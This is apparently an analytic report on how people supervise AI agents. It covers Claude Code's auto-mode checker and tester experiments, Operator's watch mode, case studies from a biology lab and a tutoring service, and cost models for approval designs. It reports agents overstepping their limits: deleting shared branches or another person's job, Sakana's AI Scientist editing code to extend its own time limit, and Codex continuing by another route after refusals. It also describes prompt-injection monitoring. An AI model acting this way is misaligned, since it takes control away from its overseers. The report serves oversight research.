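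The checker first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it checks the action again, reasoning step by step, and may let it through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full process 0.4%. When the checker blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

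The checker should stop actions like one in Anthropic's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent found branches on a shared server whose names matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Auto mode moves the user from in the loop to on the loop for most actions. It also has an on-call element, since it calls the user back after repeated blocks, but it doesn't require her to monitor the agent. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. Vorwerck also describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who usually keeps three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three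 proposed code changes ready in the morning.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published its main evidence for the change a week before it took effect. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

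The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining numbers can be calculated from these.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
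| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the checker or the tester could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Asking the tester about every command therefore adds 0.6 percentage points to what the checker catches alone.

A human reviewer is most useful as a second safeguard if she catches what the checker misses. But testers refused only 5% (6 of 116) of the commands that the checker allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p < .01). Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

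It also matters who makes the final decision. If the checker referred every command it wanted to block to the tester, and she decided as she did in the experiment, only the 137 commands that both rejected would be stopped, or 13.0%. This is slightly worse than the tester alone. People would presumably be more careful if they knew that the checker had objected, but a smaller experiment suggests that being asked about fewer actions does not make them more careful.

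In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one condition, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in a condition where they decided on all 18 actions. The prompts described each action neutrally, so a clear warning might have worked better. Some participants may also have approved the lounge pass because they liked it, since no real money or messages were involved.

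### Do developers stop reading?

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. The 5% figure may be closer to everyday use, since Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

The decline could have causes other than fatigue. Testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts may have become complacent. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been people who click quickly. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could randomize when the dangerous prompt appears and give some testers a break before it.

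Low stakes could explain part of the poor result at every stage. The testers were not working on their own projects and may reasonably have assumed that damage to a test environment didn't matter. A developer whose only copy of a month's work is on the machine would probably read the prompts more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was judging their work, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because its customers get more out of an agent that stops less often.

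### What the user knows and the checker does not

The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which are probably the easiest kind for a checker to recognise. Anthropic had tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which its own agents had gone further than the user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Some of these cases were included only because an employee had refused the action, so people had been catching mistakes of this kind.

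In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. A user has an advantage over the checker here because she knows what she meant and does not have to infer it from her messages. Inserting a dangerous command into a prompt does not test this advantage, because the command is wrong whatever the tester intended. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much an attentive user would add, though it gives little reason to expect users to be attentive.

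Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison, who blogs about AI agents, would rather run them without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which makes a dangerous command matter much less, whoever approves it.

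### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

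These figures are observational, so they avoid the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. Some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better.

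The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose they flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, out of equal numbers of sessions in each mode. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then be seriously harmful, making auto mode slightly worse. The comparison shows that manual approval often failed to prevent serious harm, but not that auto mode caused the difference.

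### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone cannot show whether people are reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of all commands.

Users respond differently when the agent presents a plan of what it intends to do, and they reject 39% of plans. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the job in ordinary language, and let users judge whether the agent is about to do what they want. Rejecting a plan can also be a normal part of working out what to build, so the figure does not measure how often users find dangerous mistakes. But it suggests that the same people who approve commands with little scrutiny will engage with a request they can judge.

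On the file server, the deletion command might be one line containing a folder name and a date, but the plan would show the administrator what the agent means by "unused". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show the raw command on one line, which is the form that gives the approver the least information. Mitchell and colleagues note that, to judge such a line properly, the approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and its earlier actions.

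In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better permission prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request itself looks harmless, like the clearances that Olson and Sarter's pilots accepted without noticing the extra changes.

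Eighty volunteers reviewed 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
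| The same facts, combined into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two prompts, 7.9 percentage points, could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

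Reviewers who saw only a short description still refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differ in many ways, but an obvious reason for the higher rate is that there were only 12 requests and half were unsafe. Problems are rare in real use, so these figures probably overstate how well every kind of prompt works.

Better prompts also take longer to read. The statement of consequences took 17 seconds longer than the short description, which adds up to 28 minutes a day for a developer who sees 100 prompts. A designer who wants people to read the longer prompts has to show prompts less often.

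Asking less often may not be enough, though. In another of Yan's conditions, participants first chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked each time about four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but when the assistant did ask, participants approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. Overall, they stopped 40% of those actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. Yan assigned some participants to this condition without randomising them, which weakens the comparison, but it still counts against the idea that people approve bad actions only because they are tired of prompts.

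### Experienced users interrupt more

People may be better at watching an agent and stepping in than at approving its commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. The data predate auto mode, so users who wanted fewer prompts had to change the settings themselves.

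Users also interrupted the agent more often over the same range of experience, from about 5% of turns for new users to about 9% for experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to actively monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. In this report's terms, users move from in the loop to on the loop and stay engaged.

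The same numbers could also arise without any extra attention. A user who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing a prompt. Once she has switched the prompts off, she has to interrupt to make the same correction, so interruptions go up even if she notices no more than before. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, as Anthropic acknowledges. And because the rate is per turn, it depends on how much the agent does in a turn. If new users' turns contained 10 actions on average and experienced users' turns 20, the interruption rates would be almost the same, at one per 200 actions and one per 222.

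The reasons for interrupting are also inconclusive. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Many of these users were certainly paying attention to the agent, but few of the listed reasons suggest they were catching something dangerous. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

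A researcher could test whether experienced users are monitoring by inserting a harmful action into a session with automatic approval and measuring how many users stop it, and how quickly. Anthropic's August experiment used this kind of test on people who approve actions, but not on people who watch. Until someone tests them too, experienced users' higher interruption rate is only weak evidence that they supervise well on the loop.

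### When the agent asks for help

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, which makes it partly an on-call design. Anthropic found that it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on those complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting.

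Asking more often on harder tasks is a good sign, because it suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is uncertain. But the number of questions doesn't measure whether the agent asks the right ones. As with Waymo's cars in the construction zones, the serious failures occur when the system does not detect that it should ask. Another user in Anthropic's examples said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else and one question would have been enough to find out. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask for clarification, gives a milder example, in which an agent told to "organize" some data sorted it in ascending order without asking what the user wanted.

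A refusal can also be ambiguous, because it does not tell the agent whether the user objects to the command itself or to its purpose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and he could not tell whether that route respected his refusals. If the administrator refuses a command to delete the 4,000 files and the agent moves them off the server instead, it has obeyed her literally but may still have lost the contracts.

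### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Before starting a job, the developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with the agent. Afterwards they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and when they did, they mostly skimmed its log.

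This fits poorly with the picture of experienced users as active monitors. However, 12 of the 17 worked for the same company, and they tended to give the agent small jobs, which leave less to watch. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues a year later, 69% of 107 software practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. Both findings can be true, since the survey asked which of these things people do, and someone who interrupts an agent once a week would say yes.

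People may also overrate their own attention. In the same survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default; some chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 14% of clearly dangerous commands. They were different people working under different conditions, but a group in which half read every prompt carefully should refuse far more than that.

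Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers use when they review finished work. They treat the plan as a reliable account of what the agent did. They take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. They skim summaries and changes for anything odd. When they don't know a programming language or library, they tend to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in a language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit".

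The shortcuts save a great deal of time, and some of them are reasonable. A good set of tests may well find more faults than a tired person reading thousands of lines. But each shortcut fails in a predictable way. A developer who helped write the plan has a good basis for anticipating the agent's actions, but she will miss any step where it departed from the plan. Trusting the agent in areas she doesn't know well is more worrying, because she is least able to notice a mistake there.

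Tests also don't show what else the agent did while writing the code. If it deleted a colleague's files to free up disk space, the new code may still pass every test. Reviewing afterwards works well for code, because a developer can reject a bad change before it reaches anyone else. To prevent the deletion, she would have had to stop the agent before it acted.

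## Supervising agents in a biology laboratory, a tutoring service and a web browser

Some work is harder than code to check before it does harm. In a laboratory, an agent can use the wrong method and still get the right number. In a tutoring service, a student reads an AI's answer before any supervisor does. A browser agent can send an email that nobody can unsend.

### Checking an agent's science

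*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab work. The team gives an agent a task, such as drawing a plot or computing a summary statistic, and examines its output and logs afterwards instead of watching it continuously.

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, observation of its steps and assumptions, control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time. The first two are close to situation awareness and the last two to authority. Intervention depends on the other three, because a supervisor who can't tell when to pause the agent isn't helped by a pause button. In the products they observed, builders mostly provided intervention and some control, partly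 because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

**Auditing afterwards.** In one task, the agent had to use video of walking fruit flies to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The lab calculates averages for each fly and then averages those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with figures inside the accepted tolerance, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded.

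When they reviewed its procedure, they found that it had used a single fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

An agent's method matters even when its answer is correct. Suppose three flies speed up by 1, 5 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 5. An agent that copies the middle fly's measurement three times also gets 5, but the three identical reactions make the result look far more certain than it is. With the next group of flies, the agent might copy a measurement far from the average and get the wrong answer.

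Passi and Singh do not report how long the review took. To illustrate the burden of auditing, they cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words when asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that the explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

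The scientists were also looking for errors, unlike most users. In everyday AI use, people often don't notice when their checking lapses, according to a preliminary study of 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026).

**Monitoring during the work.** In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo first checked a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't alternate, a scientist can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong.

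Some errors leave the plot looking plausible. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run. A short artificial recording with known labels would be a better check, because every switch between standing and swinging would appear one frame early or late.

The plot, which Passi and Singh present as an example of real-time monitoring, is closer to a checkpoint between two steps of an analysis. It shows what a useful checkpoint might contain, but not how well a person can follow an agent live. Passi and Singh expect live monitoring to be harder than auditing because the supervisor has to interpret the same large amount of information while the agent keeps working.

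A scientist can also steer an agent beforehand by restricting what it may touch or telling it how to do the job. The team debated how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for handling the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' work.

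A scientist who only wants a correct analysis needn't worry about that, but she does have to spend time writing out the method. In a small experiment, Ryo found that the maximal prompt cost more than the minimal one because it used more tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies charge, while the agent seems to have done only a little better with it. Ryo had expected the minimal prompt to cost more because the agent would have to explore.

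Steering can prevent only failures that someone anticipates. An instruction to average each fly separately might have prevented the shortcut, but someone would have had to suspect that an agent would take it. Limits can also fail if the agent can change them. When Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

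These incidents come from one laboratory and were chosen because they are instructive. They show how a competent supervisor can miss an error at each stage, but not how often this happens.

### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

The scientists could rerun a faulty analysis before anyone relied on it. The university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months could not correct errors in time because they were on the loop asynchronously, reading the AI learning assistant's chats only afterwards.

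A statistics course with 159 students had eight tutors. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the term. If each interaction was a separate conversation and no two tutors reviewed the same one, the tutors would cover 480 of them in twelve weeks at the minimum rate, or about a fifth.

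The researchers attended weekly meetings, held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. In the first workshop, tutors called the work "boring" and "tedious". They did not know whether their feedback had any effect, and for the first two months it did not change the assistant. The lecturer wanted to make sure the feedback was good before exposing students to changes based on it.

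In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes together.

| Change | What it allowed | Tutors' response |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing chats by features such as length | Valued it for making the work less repetitive |
| Save for later | Returning to a chat | Seldom discussed it; one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on their own reviews | Wanted comments more often |
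| Peer sharing | Showing a chat to the other tutors | Felt more of a sense of community |
| Student messaging | Sending a student a correction | Could intervene more directly, but students could not reply |
| Revised assistant | Seeing the assistant follow some of their earlier feedback | Saw more purpose in the work, but wanted continuous updates |

The revised assistant gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the solution. By the second workshop, tutors had a clearer idea of why they were reviewing chats, which was mainly to improve the assistant for future students. They still found the task repetitive and were unsure how much their feedback mattered.

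The questionnaire results on motivation were mixed. Ratings of stimulation became more varied, which suggests that the changes helped some tutors more than others. Tutors rated the work as somewhat less tolerable, perhaps because the end of term was busy. Although they liked sharing chats, all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so. The researchers suspect that the new feature made tutors notice the social contact they lacked.

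The clearest improvement was in "mastery", which rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Before the changes, only one tutor's rating had risen between weeks 5 and 9, so practice alone is an unlikely explanation. But the score was based on whether tutors had clear goals and received information about their performance. The new inbox supplied such information directly, so a higher score doesn't mean that tutors had become better at finding the assistant's mistakes.

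Faas and colleagues did not measure attention or the quality of reviews. There are only hints about attention, such as a tutor who eventually no longer wanted to read the chats. Quality would have been hard to measure because nobody had defined a good answer from the assistant. One tutor noticed having criticised a behaviour in one chat and its opposite in another. A better interface can make such contradictions visible, but somebody responsible for the course has to resolve them.

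The popular conversation filter might have made oversight worse in one respect, since mistakes in dull chats may go unread if tutors pick the chats they find most interesting. Several tutors also named learning from the assistant as a benefit of the job, but Faas and colleagues warn that this may make tutors less able to judge it independently.

This was action research, in which researchers study a workplace, change something with the workers' help and observe the result. This method is good for discovering what bothers people in a real job over several months, which a one-hour experiment could easily miss. It gives much weaker evidence about remedies here, because the researchers introduced all six changes at once, the tutors used them for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. The study supports trying the filter and peer sharing elsewhere, but it does not show that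 either makes reviewers more accurate.

### Operator, which stopped when the user left

OpenAI's Operator, launched in January 2025, posed a more urgent problem because it acted on live websites. It looked at screenshots of a browser and used a mouse and keyboard to do jobs such as ordering groceries or managing email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, without safeguards, the model made 13 harmful or annoying errors on 100 typical tasks. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

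OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, refused some high-risk jobs, such as banking transactions, and handed the browser to the user to enter passwords and payment details. Before an action with outside effects, such as sending an email or placing an order, it asked the user for confirmation, which put the user in the loop for that action.

Operator also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, in which it paused if the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the job on returning. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* says that this close supervision would let users catch mistakes directly.

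A user in Operator's watch mode was on the loop. Most on-the-loop systems keep running if the supervisor stops watching, but Operator stopped, much as a train brakes when the driver releases a dead man's handle. In the file server case, watch mode would have paused the deletion when the administrator went to lunch.

However, the test for presence was crude. Like the sensor that detects a driver's hand on the steering wheel, it did not measure whether the user was paying attention. Someone who kept the page open and occasionally moved the mouse while talking on the phone might well have passed.

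OpenAI tested whether Operator asked for confirmation when it should, and on 607 tasks it did so 92% of the time on average. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain the calculation. If Operator asks for confirmation before 92% of its mistakes, users would have to catch about 98% of those to cut the risk by 90%. If they caught only 14%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's coding experiment, the risk would fall by about 13%. Operator's users probably did better, since its questions were less frequent and in plain language, but 98% seems very optimistic.

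A website can contain hidden or misleading instructions meant to hijack an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. To guard against this, OpenAI relied on a monitoring model as well as the user. The model paused Operator when it detected a possible attack, and was not subject to the boredom that can affect a person in watch mode. It caught 76 of 77 test attacks and raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

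### From watching to being on call

OpenAI kept watch mode for a while, first in a later version of Operator built on its o3 model and then in ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator's functions. OpenAI also gave its Atlas browser an agent mode and told users to monitor what the agent did. Willison complained that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be expecting the user to watch carefully at all times.

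By late 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn these products. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August as the browser's last day, and its *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work. This newer service can operate a browser on a cloud computer, and it keeps working after the user closes the app or turns off her own computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* does not mention a watch mode.

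ChatGPT still pauses for the user to confirm consequential actions, and also when a task requires a sign-in or more information. By default, it requests approval before visiting a new website, although users can let it approve sites that it classifies as safe. If it gets stuck, it requests that the user take over. Users therefore now step in when prompted, whereas previously they watched the agent on sensitive sites.

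This spares people a dull monitoring job, but they have to be able to take over when asked. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that in August 2026 its reviewer sometimes could not take over because the screen froze or the login panel did not appear. Taking over worked better on a phone. A user who returns after an hour also has to work out what the agent has been doing.

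Other products have also shifted more of the checking to software. Company administrators can let OpenAI's Codex review eligible browser actions automatically, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. They can limit how long a user's approval of a website lasts, and block sites even if the user approves them.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes automatic checking as the default in the newer version of its browser side panel. Claude still needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information, and is not allowed to make purchases or permanently delete files in any mode. For work involving money or important files, Anthropic advises users to "stay close and review what Claude does". Users can ignore this advice, whereas Operator continued only if they stayed close.

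The newer panel has also dropped a useful step from manual approval, in which Claude first presented a plan listing the websites it would use and the approach it would take. Now Claude may ask a question or two and then requests approval for each action. Coding-agent users reject plans far more often than commands, so Anthropic may have removed the request that people were most likely to think about.

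### Did being present help users understand?

OpenAI's published tests of Operator measured the model's behaviour, including how often it asked for confirmation. They did not measure whether users in watch mode knew which account it was using or what it would do next, so they provide no direct evidence that requiring people to be present improved their understanding.

An experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to the question. Participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on eight others, on websites designed to manipulate their choices. But they watched Operator on video with playback controls. Someone who can rewind has a better chance of understanding what happened than someone watching live, so even a good result would not show that watch mode worked.

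A user who was present could still have helped without understanding much of what Operator was doing. If Operator opened a stranger's email thread, a user who glanced at the screen could stop it without knowing why it had done so. A glance would help much less with an error that looked normal, such as a reminder set for Tuesday instead of Monday.

### What each supervisor could know in time

The supervisors in these cases had very different information when they could still do something.

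| Supervisor | Chance to intervene | Could know by then | Could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist writing a prompt | Before the run | The task, the data and familiar failures | Any shortcut she did not anticipate |
| Scientist checking the leg plot | Between steps | Whether the data resemble a walking fly | Labels shifted by one frame |
| Scientist auditing a run | Before using the result | The output and a log of the agent's steps | A wrong method that gives a plausible number |
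| Tutor reviewing a chat | After the student has the answer | The whole conversation | Whether the student was misled |
| Operator user in watch mode | While the agent acts | What is on the screen | Why the agent is doing it and what comes next |
| Operator user asked to confirm | Just before the action | The proposed action | A mistake from an earlier step |
| Cloud browser user on call | When the agent asks | The question and the progress shown in the chat | Anything the agent did not ask about |

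Supervisors generally know more the longer they wait to intervene, but they can prevent less, as Dekker and Woods found with air traffic controllers. The scientists lose little by waiting because the agent can analyse the saved video of the flies again. The tutors also have a complete record, but they can only use it to correct a misled student afterwards or improve answers for the next one.

The best time for a browser user to check an agent's work is often just before an action takes effect, when most of the work is visible. A confirmation showing the date of the medication reminder would have let the user compare it with her prescription. In watch mode, she would have had to notice the date as Operator typed it. If she overlooked an error then, she might not have discovered it until she had missed a dose.

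## Choosing and testing a supervision design for an AI agent

A browser agent takes few important actions, so its user can confirm each one just before it takes effect. An agent that maintains a company's customer database may make thousands of changes a month, far more than anyone can study. Suppose it corrects addresses, merges duplicate customers, removes unused parts of the database, deletes expired records and sends data to partner companies. The company must decide which changes its database administrator should approve, which she should only monitor and which to leave to software.

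### Sorting the agent's actions

The choice of supervision design depends mainly on whether anyone can undo an action, how soon a mistake would cause harm, how often the agent takes the action, and whether the administrator could recognise a mistake from the approval request.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Time until a mistake does harm | Times a month | What she would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
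| Correct an address | Yes, if the database keeps the old one | Days, until the next parcel goes out | Thousands | Where the new address came from |
| Merge two customers | Yes, but with difficulty once new orders arrive | Hours | Hundreds | Both records side by side |
| Remove an unused column | Only from a backup | Seconds, if a program still uses it | A few | Which programs use the column |
| Delete expired records | Until the last backup containing them expires | Weeks | Dozens | The rule for "expired" and some examples |
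| Send data to a partner | No | Immediate | Dozens | The recipient and the data |

The agent can correct addresses without approval, because mistakes do little harm and there is time to fix them. Sending data to a partner and removing a column both need a check beforehand. The administrator cannot judge a column's removal from the command alone, because it doesn't list the programs that depend on the column. The company could add that list to the request, or first run those programs on a test copy of the database with the column removed.

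How the agent gives its commands also matters. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a typed call, which names an operation and its inputs, is easier to check than the same operation carried out through a screen. If the agent has to request "merge customers 4471 and 8032", the database can verify that the agent has permission, reject an invalid customer number and record the request. If the agent clicks through the staff's usual software instead, a checker has to work out from the clicks that a merge is about to happen.

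### When a veto can work

For some actions, the company may let the agent go ahead unless the administrator stops it. This can prevent irreversible harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

The time to notice and the time until harm both start when the agent announces the action, or when the action begins if the agent doesn't announce it. After noticing, the supervisor has to understand the action and then respond.

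Suppose the agent merges 600 pairs of customer records at 2 p.m., and the invoicing program sends bills based on the merged records at 2:30. The administrator looks at the agent's log every 20 minutes. She then needs 10 minutes to realise that it has merged fathers and sons who share a name, and 5 more to stop the invoices. On average she looks at the log 10 minutes after the merge and stops the invoices with 5 minutes to spare. But a quarter of the time she looks more than 15 minutes after the merge, and the bills go out. A designer therefore has to check that the supervisor can act in time when her response is slow as well as when it is average.

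An alert would help her notice sooner, and a side-by-side view of the merged records would help her understand. The company could also hold the invoices until the next morning, which is probably the best remedy because it works even if she is in a meeting.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the supervisor will judge correctly, but failing it makes the veto nearly worthless. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes how the American Patriot missile system in automatic mode gave its operators about 15 seconds to reject a decision to fire. That was too little time to find out whether a target was real and whether it was friendly. Another mode required operators to approve each decision, but crews usually left the system in automatic. In 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

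### What each design costs

A company can compare designs by estimating what each would cost in a month:

expected cost = N·p·(1 − d)·L + N·c

Reviewing an action is worthwhile only if the loss the review is expected to prevent, d·p·L, is greater than the cost of the review, c. Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that review catches, and L is the loss from each harmful action that review misses.

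The inputs in this example are invented, though Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers partly guided the catch rates. The agent makes 10,000 reversible changes and 200 irreversible ones a month. In each group, one change in 1,000 is harmful. A harmful change costs $500 if it is reversible and $50,000 if it is irreversible. Without review, the expected monthly loss is $5,000 from reversible changes and $10,000 from irreversible ones.

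- **Approving everything.** The administrator spends 15 seconds on each action, which costs $0.25 at $60 an hour. She catches 5% of harmful actions, about the share that testers refused after 50 or more prompts.
- **Automatic checks.** Each check costs $0.02, including the cost of false alarms. The checker catches 80%, somewhat less than Anthropic's checker did.
- **Approving plans and irreversible steps only.** The administrator reviews 100 plans at $3 each and 200 irreversible steps at $2 each. She catches 30% of harmful changes that someone could undo and 50% of those that nobody could.

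If everything needs approval, the missed harm costs 0.95 × $15,000 = $14,250 and the reviews cost 10,200 × $0.25 = $2,550, for a total of $16,800. The table gives each design's total, rounded to the nearest $100, and shows how the totals change when one input changes. The last two rows combine automatic checks with human approval of plans and irreversible steps. In the first of the two, the administrator's mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, while in the second she catches only 10% of what the checker misses.

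| Design | Basic assumptions | Irreversible loss is $1 million | Harm is ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $15,000 | $205,000 | $1,500 |
| Approve everything | $16,800 | $197,300 | $4,000 |
| Automatic checks | $3,200 | $41,200 | $500 |
| Approve plans and irreversible steps | $9,200 | $104,200 | $1,600 |
| Both, unrelated mistakes | $2,600 | $21,600 | $1,100 |
| Both, similar mistakes | $3,600 | $37,800 | $1,200 |

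Under the basic assumptions, having the administrator review every action costs more than having no review. The two would cost the same if the administrator caught 17% of harmful actions. A more careful administrator who spent a minute on each action and caught 60% would bring the total to $16,200, still more than no review, and would need 170 hours a month.

Automatic checks do best among the single designs, but this result assumes they catch 80% of mistakes. If they caught only 40%, their cost would rise to $9,200, the same as the cost of approving plans and irreversible steps. A high catch rate is risky for a company to assume when mistakes depend on facts about its own business, such as a partner's contract having ended last week.

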